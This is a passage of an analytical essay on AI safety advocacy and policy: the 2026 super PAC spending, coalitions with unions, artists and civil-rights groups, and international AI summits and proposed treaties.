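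This is strong evidence for the fourth premise, that advocates could have known better at the time, because Klein, an experienced policy journalist, told them what was missing when he spoke on one of their favourite podcasts. It's weaker evidence that they could have acted on his advice quickly enough. He already thought attention had fallen over the previous couple of months, and trust takes longer than that to build. He was also describing preparation for a later crisis, so his advice doesn't imply that a rush of lobbying would have produced a law in 2023.

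He didn't think a pause was a winning demand either. He preferred requiring companies to meet a standard before releasing a product, which would slow down any that couldn't yet meet it.

### The collapse of FTX

The movement had recently lost its most willing election donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave about $40 million in disclosed contributions for the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. A super PAC he funded spent over $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI governance, but Flynn lost badly in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Bankman-Fried had also talked about spending $100 million or more on the 2024 elections but later backed away from the idea.

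FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used customers' money for political donations, and a jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. Throughout 2023, a new political fund with links to effective altruism would have reminded politicians of donations they were trying to give back.

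But FTX had not been paying for an AI safety campaign. Bankman-Fried's super PAC mainly promoted pandemic prevention, and Flynn's defeat suggests that its operators had a lot to learn. The movement had another rich supporter in Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, who had given about $20 million to help Democrats in 2016. He could legally have spent his own money on candidates who wanted to regulate AI, but after FTX collapsed he had good reasons to be cautious.

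### The shortage of advocates

Green-Lowe's estimate of three researchers for every advocate comes from comparing full-time-equivalent staff in each kind of work across AI governance organisations. A former colleague of his thinks five to one is more realistic. The ratio depends heavily on how one classifies people, since someone who writes a paper and spends the next month explaining it to officials could count as either. The estimate is for 2025, but the share of advocates was probably no higher in 2023, when several of the advocacy groups were new or didn't yet exist.

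The same colleague estimates that advocacy receives less than 3% of all AI safety funding. There are some legitimate reasons for a low share. Bad advocacy can turn a political party against AI safety or help pass a flawed law, while a bad research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. Skilled advocates are also scarce, because most successful ones have at least ten years of experience and the movement gives beginners few ways to get it.

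The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Green-Lowe's public appeal that spring started an argument about whether the organisation deserved to survive. One donor considered the group the best available use of extra money and gave $10,000. Another reader worried that all the major funders had declined and probably knew something they couldn't say in public. Green-Lowe had mentioned in the appeal that some people had heard from third parties that the group wasn't a good thing to fund.

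The former colleague later gave a mixed account of the organisation. He said it had hired too quickly, had people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. When asked about its impact, he said nobody really knew. Several people familiar with the funders had told him that these faults mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and he came to give the faults more weight.

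I think Green-Lowe is right that the movement had too few advocates, but his own organisation's closure is poor evidence for it. Funders can reasonably reject one lobbying group and still want a better one. It is more awkward that in mid-2025, two years after Altman's hearing, Green-Lowe's colleague knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive federal bill.

### The super PACs

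The industry organised first. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors. It wanted a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025), which in practice meant replacing state laws with lighter federal rules. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network copied the methods of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. Leading the Future had one committee for Democrats, one for Republicans and a non-profit that could run advertisements without naming its donors.

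Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta had started its own super PAC, partly to fight state rules. Guardrails Alliance, another committee opposed to the industry's committees, followed in June 2026.

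The safety side had plenty of money by the autumn of 2026. Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending figures and election results here come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

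| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

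The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for the House in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. His defeat could discourage other legislators from regulating AI.

But Leading the Future lost some support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, NDTV Profit reported. The network's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it.

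Most of the AI money went into primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can make an unknown candidate familiar. The two networks spent $50.7 million there, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, according to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS. Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) likewise found that both had largely stopped supporting candidates in most general elections.

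The win rates are therefore weak evidence of which side was more effective. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were already expected to win, and that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First also benefited from a strong Democratic result. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, as Lau and colleagues report, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

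A winning candidate doesn't always do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that it also backed Jay Obernolte in California. He introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month as his primary.

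### Wiener's election and the exit polls

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in San Francisco. Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, and he promised to pursue federal AI safety standards backed by fines, according to Crowell & Moring.

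Wiener was already well known for his work on housing and gay rights, so it's hard to credit AI or Public First with his victory. But his win does show that a politician could write the country's most disputed AI safety bill and still be elected in a city where many AI companies are based. Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat with Public First's help. Both will know the details of AI legislation when they take office, which few members did in 2023.

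Voters had become much more worried about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%), according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

These figures overstate how many people base their vote on AI, because people are more likely to say data centres matter when asked about them directly. When NBC asked voters in October to choose the most important issue, only 3% picked data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). According to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most voters in a survey of about 80,000 chose the economy or the state of democracy. Reason also found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended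 to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents had turned against data centres too.

People who dislike data centres often worry about electricity bills, and may have no view on whether a developer should test a model for biological risks. But the two concerns overlap, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed new data centres in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A legislator who wants to regulate frontier models can now expect the public to be more receptive than in 2023, but this doesn't amount to a mandate for a particular law.

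### What the movement could have built in 2023

The law on non-profits limited the movement's options, though less than people sometimes assume. Most research organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can claim a tax deduction. Such a charity can't support or oppose candidates, but it can do some lobbying. Under the formula many charities choose, it may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. For a charity that spends $2 million, that comes to:

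$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

That would pay for one or two lobbyists. An organisation that wants to do more can register under section 501(c)(4), as the Center for AI Policy did. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without a fixed limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations and charitable accounts can't easily fund it.

The movement could therefore have funded a serious lobbying team in 2023. Ten experienced people might have cost $2–3 million a year, including offices and expenses, while the movement's funders were spending tens of millions on AI safety. Moskovitz, or another rich supporter who didn't need the deduction, could have paid for the team personally. A team that already knew the relevant committees could have spent that summer asking for a reporting duty in the defence bill. The Center for AI Policy's founders instead had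 to learn how Washington worked.

A fund as large as Public First's was much less realistic in 2023. Half of its money came from Anthropic, which was then a young company with little revenue and had to raise billions of dollars to train its models. Most voters wouldn't have responded to its message, because they weren't yet worried about AI in their daily lives. There were also no regular congressional elections that year, so a super PAC could only have promised to support or oppose candidates in 2024.

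A safety movement that depends on Anthropic's money will also find it harder than one with its own money to campaign for a halt to frontier training, or for a licensing requirement that Anthropic might fail to meet. Anthropic wants some regulation, but it trains frontier models and has its own views about what the rules should be.

A good lobbying team would still have faced the Senate's 60-vote rule. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point after the midterms, when he advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. He has an interest in making the task sound difficult, but he is right about the number of votes needed. Even with $63 million and a Democratic landslide, Public First helped elect only ten members of Congress.

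## Labour unions, artists and civil-rights groups as possible allies

Public First had money but no members. Unions and civil-rights organisations have millions of members between them and had worked with legislators for decades before ChatGPT. Many were already campaigning on AI in 2023, often together, but the safety movement was mostly outside this broad coalition.

### What these groups were fighting for

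Hollywood's writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Under the new contract, a studio can't use a chatbot to cut a writer's fee. Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that if a studio generates a screenplay and hires someone to improve it, it must treat that person as the first writer, not pay only for a rewrite. A studio also can't force writers to use AI, and it must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. The union didn't win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, though it reserved the right to argue that the contract or existing law already forbids this.

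The actors struck on 14 July and stayed out for 118 days. According to the Authors Guild, studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and reuse the scans for any purpose. The studios denied planning this. The contract requires an actor's consent for a "digital replica". Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) reports that actors generally get paid when a studio uses a replica they helped to make on set, but that the contract sets no minimum payment for one built from existing footage. The deal also allowed "synthetic performers", characters generated by AI trained on real actors. Justine Bateman, who had advised the union on AI, attacked this, arguing that a film without human actors needs no crew either. According to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, about 78% of voters approved the contract, on a turnout of 38%.

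While such a contract lasts, a studio can't drop its terms because a competitor is moving faster. Anthropic later did roughly that with its promise to pause. The unions won these terms because studios need writers and actors. Safety advocates would have had similar leverage over AI companies only if the companies' own researchers had been willing to stop work. The contracts also don't affect how OpenAI tests a model, because they bind film studios.

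Artists who wanted to restrain AI companies directly took them to court. In January 2023, visual artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt for using their work to train image generators. The judge at first dismissed most of the claims but let one artist, Sarah Andersen, pursue hers against Stability (Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt*). The judge has since moved the hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action to September 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026)). The Authors Guild and 17 novelists, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, sued OpenAI in September 2023 (Authors Guild 2023). In Britain, Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability in 2025, having dropped its main copyright claim during the trial (Castanet's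 *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*). Authors did better against Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books.

Civil-rights groups mostly wanted to restrict the government's own use of AI. In August 2023 nine organisations asked President Biden to use his coming executive order to make the "AI Bill of Rights" binding on federal agencies and contractors. The 2022 White House document called for protection from discrimination by algorithms, among other things, but created no duties. The organisations wrote that the government shouldn't use an AI system "unless it is shown to be effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory" (quoted in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public*, 2023).

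More than 60 groups signed a second letter in September, published by the Center for American Progress (2023). They wanted the rules to cover the police and the national security agencies, and to take full effect within a year. The signatories included the NAACP and big unions of teachers, service employees and communications workers, but none of the main AI safety organisations.

The same happened in Britain. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the people AI affected most. The signatories included Amnesty International and the American and British union federations, which represent millions of workers. They thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about extinction when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated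 by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Much of this criticism came from researchers in AI ethics, who study existing harms such as biased software and surveillance. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited one of the field's best-known papers, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Three days later, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper rejected the letter in a reply published by DAIR (2023), a research institute she had founded after leaving Google.

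They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for AI-generated media. But they thought the institute was spreading "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds and ignoring what companies were already doing, such as taking artists' work without permission. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. They also objected to longtermism, a moral view that gives great weight to people in the far future, because they thought it led its followers to neglect people alive now. It didn't help that Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor, giving about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

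The extinction statement made things worse because company heads had signed it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company Middle East that some of the signatories were among the few people who could stop AI development themselves. She compared them to an American president asking somebody to please issue an executive order. Dan Hendrycks answered that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to work only on them.

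*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, December 2023) is a fairly balanced guide to the quarrel. It describes several ways in which talk of extinction can serve an AI company. Such talk makes the product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It makes the company's executives look like the only people who can control the danger, and it may encourage expensive rules that smaller competitors can't afford. It can also draw attention away from copyright and surveillance.

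Safety advocates, in turn, complained that their critics dismissed them with insults such as "fetish" instead of arguments. They compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to one factual question, whether AI could escape human control. Safety researchers think it eventually could, while the ethics side considers it very unlikely in the foreseeable future. People who disagree about that will also disagree about how to divide money and attention, and some will suspect the other side of bad faith.

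The critics' point about company interests is a good reason to check who benefits from a proposed law, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Their claim that talk of extinction hides present harms is weaker. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. The experiments don't settle whether such talk took up officials' time. The Bletchley summit supports the critics on that question, since Sunak had a limited guest list and chose to focus on frontier risks. Biden's order is evidence against them, because it dealt with discrimination and workers' rights at length.

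Bristow and colleagues were most worried about "ideological sorting", in which people's opinions on separate questions settle into two opposing sets. Few people can then surprise their own side by vouching for the other, and political parties can take over the dispute and produce deadlock. They stressed that the two camps were caricatures and that plenty of people fitted neither. Even so, feelings were strong enough that they withheld some references and did not name anyone who had commented on drafts. In their September 2024 revision, they still thought the divide had not become entirely party-political.

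### Why safety advocates kept their distance

Safety advocates preferred to persuade experts and officials. Leicht traces this to effective altruism's early decision to be an elite movement with little appeal to the general public. In 2023 advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. Allying with the civil-rights groups would have made it harder to appeal to both. When 16 members of Congress took up those groups' demand in an October 2023 letter, all of them were Democrats (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023).

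This caution didn't protect the movement for long. By early 2025, Leicht writes, Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough to retaliate against it, but Democrats didn't care enough to defend it. If the movement was going to be seen as partisan anyway, it might as well have had partisan allies.

The movement's ties to AI companies were probably a bigger obstacle. Less than four months after Sam Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, the Authors Guild sued OpenAI. Writers who believed OpenAI had stolen their books had little reason to trust a campaign Altman had endorsed.

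The safety movement made some attempts to reach out. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* found "considerable overlap" between what safety and ethics researchers wanted from regulators. It backed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the big technology companies and later signed the letter to Sunak. It also supported rules on training data, partly because they could stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. But the document was one page long, and turning shared policy goals into a joint campaign takes much more work.

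### Where their interests overlapped

| Measure | What safety advocates wanted | What the other groups wanted | Was a joint demand realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Tests for catastrophic abilities | Tests for discrimination and errors | Yes, but the tests would differ |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm from advanced models | Developers can't push all responsibility onto their customers | Yes |
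| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report a hidden danger | Workers can report abuses without losing their jobs | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Reports of escapes, thefts and dangerous misuse | Reports of harm to workers and the public | Yes, if the definition covers both |
| Disclosure of training data | Closer oversight of development | Artists learn whether a company used their work | Probably |
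| Copyright payments | Rarely a priority | Consent and payment for artists | Only as a trade |
| Licences for frontier models | A way to block dangerous models | Some feared that licences would entrench large firms | Difficult |

Liability was probably the best fit among the larger measures. Suppose a lender buys a general-purpose model, uses it to screen applicants and wrongly turns many of them down. AI Now complained that the model's developer could use a standard disclaimer to leave the lender with all the blame. The Future of Life Institute later proposed joint and several liability for harm caused by advanced models, which would let the applicants recover full damages from either company. It also wanted strict liability for the most advanced models. Its *Policymaking In The Pause* had also recommended standards for identifying AI-generated content, which DAIR wanted too.

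Audits show why agreement in principle might not have been enough. An audit of a hiring tool checks whether it rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, while an audit of a frontier model may check whether it can help make a pathogen. One law could require both, but safety advocates usually keep their bills short and popular by covering only a handful of frontier developers. Most hiring tools come from other companies, so such a bill would give civil-rights groups very little. Covering those companies would win the groups' support but also create thousands of new opponents.

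Whistleblower protection avoids this problem. An engineer who reports a skipped safety test and a clerk who reports a biased benefits system both need protection from being fired, and unions have fought for such protection in many industries. It was also among the easiest measures to get through Congress. A joint campaign for it in 2023 would have taken little effort and might have built some trust.

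The clash over licences was more serious, because people who think a few companies already have too much power don't want the government to hand them a permit that newcomers can't afford. Mozilla, which signed the letter to Sunak, also published a statement that week defending open AI models and warning that hasty regulation could concentrate power. Drafters could partly answer this worry by exempting small developers. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley went somewhat further. According to the Center for AI Safety, their framework paired licensing with strong conflict-of-interest rules and with liability for harms such as deepfakes and election interference. It had something for both camps, but no coalition of safety and civil-rights groups formed behind it.

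On copyright, artists and AI safety advocates had different goals more than directly conflicting ones. Compulsory payments might slow AI development a little, but a model trained on licensed books can be just as dangerous as one trained on stolen books. If a company paid the artists, they could reasonably stop campaigning. But artists' unions sometimes support causes beyond copyright. The Writers Guild of America East, for example, endorsed a bill against algorithmic discrimination in hiring and other important decisions.

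Even a successful alliance would probably not have produced a licensing law in 2023, because the law needed more Republican votes and the civil-rights groups' closest allies in Congress were Democrats. The groups could have helped more with a small measure that needed attention from Senate leaders, or by maintaining interest in the subject after 2023. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the 16 Democrats who took up the groups' demand, later worked on the federal FRONTIER Act.

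### The fight over state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. This is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but Congress would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws. Child-safety campaigners, unions, musicians and AI safety groups opposed the ban. So did 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. In June more than 50 civil-rights organisations asked senators to remove it, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

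Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had particular reason to care because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, offered her a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She accepted, then withdrew her support a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

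The vote suggests that artists could win over a Republican whom safety advocates might never have persuaded by warning about extinction. But fewer senators wanted to regulate AI than the margin implies. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the ban was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. It's also much easier to block a law than to pass one. A parent worried about chatbots and a governor worried about state power could both oppose the ban without agreeing on any rule for AI companies.

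Safety advocates and civil-rights groups might disagree about the next deal on federal and state AI law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws with lawsuits and threats to federal funding. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, replied that civil-rights advocates could "never support a ban on local protections while there are no federal safeguards", as quoted by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. She wanted strong federal civil-rights protections first. Some safety advocates might accept weaker state powers in exchange for a good federal law on frontier models. If that law didn't address discrimination, civil-rights groups would lose state protections and get nothing in return.

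### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

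Unlike the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement made a demand, and the heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign it, so it avoided two of the faults that critics had found in 2023. It also shows that people who agree on almost nothing else will endorse a ban on superintelligence. But most of them signed as individuals, and an actor's signature doesn't commit a union to fund or lobby for a ban. The demand also did nothing for artists seeking payment or tenants whom an algorithm had rejected.

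### The price of allies

Leicht warned in February 2025 against "poisoned wins", such as temporary alliances over job losses and data centres. He thought the safety movement would inherit its allies' enemies. If AI later displaced workers anyway, people would remember safety advocates as opponents of progress. If a broad state law drove some start-ups out of business, opponents would cite it in the next fight over frontier models. He suggested that the movement might gain credibility by distancing itself from such laws.

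One effective altruist who wants a grassroots movement gave a nearly opposite answer in 2026, arguing that the AI safety movement had gained little by being careful, since the companies had opposed SB 1047 even though it was a moderate bill. The organiser proposed building a coalition around a worry many people already have, that AI will concentrate wealth and power in a tiny elite. Safety advocates would go to union meetings, churches and town halls, learn from experienced campaigners, and stop lecturing people who oppose data centres about their mistakes. The organiser thought clumsy campaigning was usually harmless unless it turned violent.

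That last claim is too confident, since SB 1047 was a peaceful bill and still provoked lasting opposition. But Leicht's advice assumes that the movement can avoid adding to its existing enemies, and by 2026 the industry was spending tens of millions of dollars against it regardless of its allies. His warning applies best to alliances in which safety advocates endorse a law they don't believe in. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends policies that "genuinely" serve another goal as well as safety. Liability and whistleblower protection meet that standard, but a general ban on data centres meets it only for someone who wants to slow AI down.

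The organiser's best example is a new coalition in Pittsburgh that includes two unions with about 1,000 members each, an effective altruism group and the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats. It shows that some unions will work with safety advocates when asked. But nobody in the coalition represents Republicans, and a federal bill will need some Republican votes in the Senate.

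## International summits and binding agreements

A U.S. federal law would do little about models trained in China, as opponents of regulation often point out. An agreement that bound both countries would address that objection. Because both sent delegations to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, some safety advocates hoped that governments would start work on a treaty there, but the summit produced only a declaration.

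### What governments promised at Bletchley

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they acknowledged that developers might fail to keep a model under control. Few of these governments had discussed these risks a year earlier.

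Their promises were much weaker. They resolved to identify and jointly study the risks they all worried about, and to develop national policies that matched the risk. They also agreed to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities.

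The Bletchley Declaration does not require its signatories to pass laws or make companies test anything, so a government could honour it without doing anything new. It sets no threshold of computation or capability at which anyone must act, gives no one the right to inspect data centres, and contains no penalties. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and adds that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

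The more practical results came alongside the declaration. In its account to Parliament, the British government listed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, the safety policies it had encouraged companies to publish, and its new AI Safety Institute. Some in the movement were pleased. One reader of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post that reproduced the declaration, was impressed by the number and importance of the signatories and hoped agreements "with teeth" would follow.

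### The treaty that some advocates wanted

Others had called for binding measures immediately. Just before the summit, Miotti and Wasil, both then at ControlAI, wrote in *Taking control* (2023) that world leaders had "a fleeting window of opportunity" to prevent extinction, and proposed three measures. They thought conditions were unusually good because experts and the public already took the danger seriously, models were impressive but not yet catastrophic, and only a few companies could build them.

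The first was a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) Researchers from member countries would work there in secure, isolated facilities. MAGIC would also run an emergency system that could detect a dangerous model, alert officials and shut the model down. Governments would hold regular drills. In one of the paper's examples, officials test whether they can get OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

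The second was a global cap on training, initially 10^24 operations, which only MAGIC could exceed. The third, which Miotti and Wasil called gating, applied to models between that cap and a lower "danger threshold". A company could train one only if it convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Unlike scaling policies, gating put the burden of proof on the company.

These were drastic proposals. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly 20 times the cap, so no company could have trained another model like it. Even the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, signed the same week, began at 100 times the cap. Miotti and Wasil also admitted that experts didn't know how to prove a model safe. Until they did, gating might have amounted to a ban on all models above the danger threshold.

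The proposed timetable was just as ambitious. The United States or Britain would cap training at home, build the emergency system and draft a treaty. A second summit, six months after Bletchley, would consider the draft, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. Countries that refused could lose access to advanced chips or face sanctions.

Before the Bletchley summit, Miotti and Wasil graded its possible outcomes. For an "adequate" result, the middle grade, governments had to acknowledge the risk of extinction, agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI, and make an international regime a priority. The governments acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm but agreed to no limits, so the declaration falls short of "adequate."

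The movement was better prepared for international negotiations than it was for Congress. Miotti and Wasil had already drafted a treaty, and they cited a similar proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. An open letter that October, which Bengio signed, also called for an AI treaty. But no government took up any proposed treaty.

A later proposal would have required less at the start. In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, suggested a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between at least the United States and China. Development would continue until AI came too close to escaping human control, and each country would then halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders. National AI safety institutes would decide when to halt, because they knew how to test models and were independent of the companies. A developer could still train a powerful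 general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. Once the strongest countries had signed, each would have a reason to check that the others complied and that nobody else built the AI they had agreed not to build.

This proposal is roughly a scaling policy with governments in charge. It addresses the competition that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, but not the ambiguous test results Anthropic also ran into. A treaty would rely far more on such results. One reader complained that the proposal left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Its proposers conceded that a lot was missing, including when to stop.

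Treaties still have supporters. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution that called, among many other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*).

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, now gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety, but its commitments were in some ways more specific than Bletchley's. Sixteen companies promised to publish scaling policies. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to determine when a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

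The next summit, which France renamed the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. Its final statement didn't include the thresholds. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the summit brought investment announcements worth more than €100 billion, and that US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech there. About 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

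The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for different reasons. The Trump administration objected to anything that looked like international regulation. The British government said the statement wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't do enough on national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it would have rejected a stronger text.

The fourth meeting, now called the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026 and concentrated on economic development and access to AI. This time the United States signed the declaration, which was again voluntary and very general.

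Other institutions changed in the same direction. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, drew up a voluntary code of conduct that included testing for biological threats. Kraus found that its 2025 statement on AI didn't contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit. The American institute was also renamed, and was given the job of protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, it would have helped decide when American companies had to stop.

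Kraus thinks Trump was a major cause of all this, but France was planning its summit well before he won the 2024 election. Kraus traces France's change of mind to 2023, when the start-up Mistral gave the country an AI company of its own to protect. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that the costs of complying with the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral". France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration in the same month they opposed binding rules for foundation models, so signing it evidently didn't mean they were ready to regulate.

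The series was also structurally weak because each host chose its own theme and nobody had to account for what the previous meeting had promised. This allowed governments to agree in Seoul to propose risk thresholds by the Paris summit and then not discuss them there.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments finished one binding AI treaty in this period, though it has little to do with extinction risk. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Negotiations took about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

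A country that ratifies the convention must make sure its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have ways to assess and reduce risks, including, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use. It must also consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority. If a welfare office used an algorithm to refuse someone's benefits, for example, the convention would help that person find out what happened and contest the refusal.

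Its exemptions cover much of what worries safety advocates, as the Council of Europe (2024) text shows:

- Countries can choose how to deal with private companies that aren't working for the state. They can apply the convention's rules to them directly or take "other appropriate measures".
- Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside it altogether.
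- Research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy.

The last exemption would normally cover training a frontier model. The United States had pushed to let each party choose how to handle private companies, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*. Norway has declared that it will apply the rules to companies directly, while the EU will rely on its AI Act.

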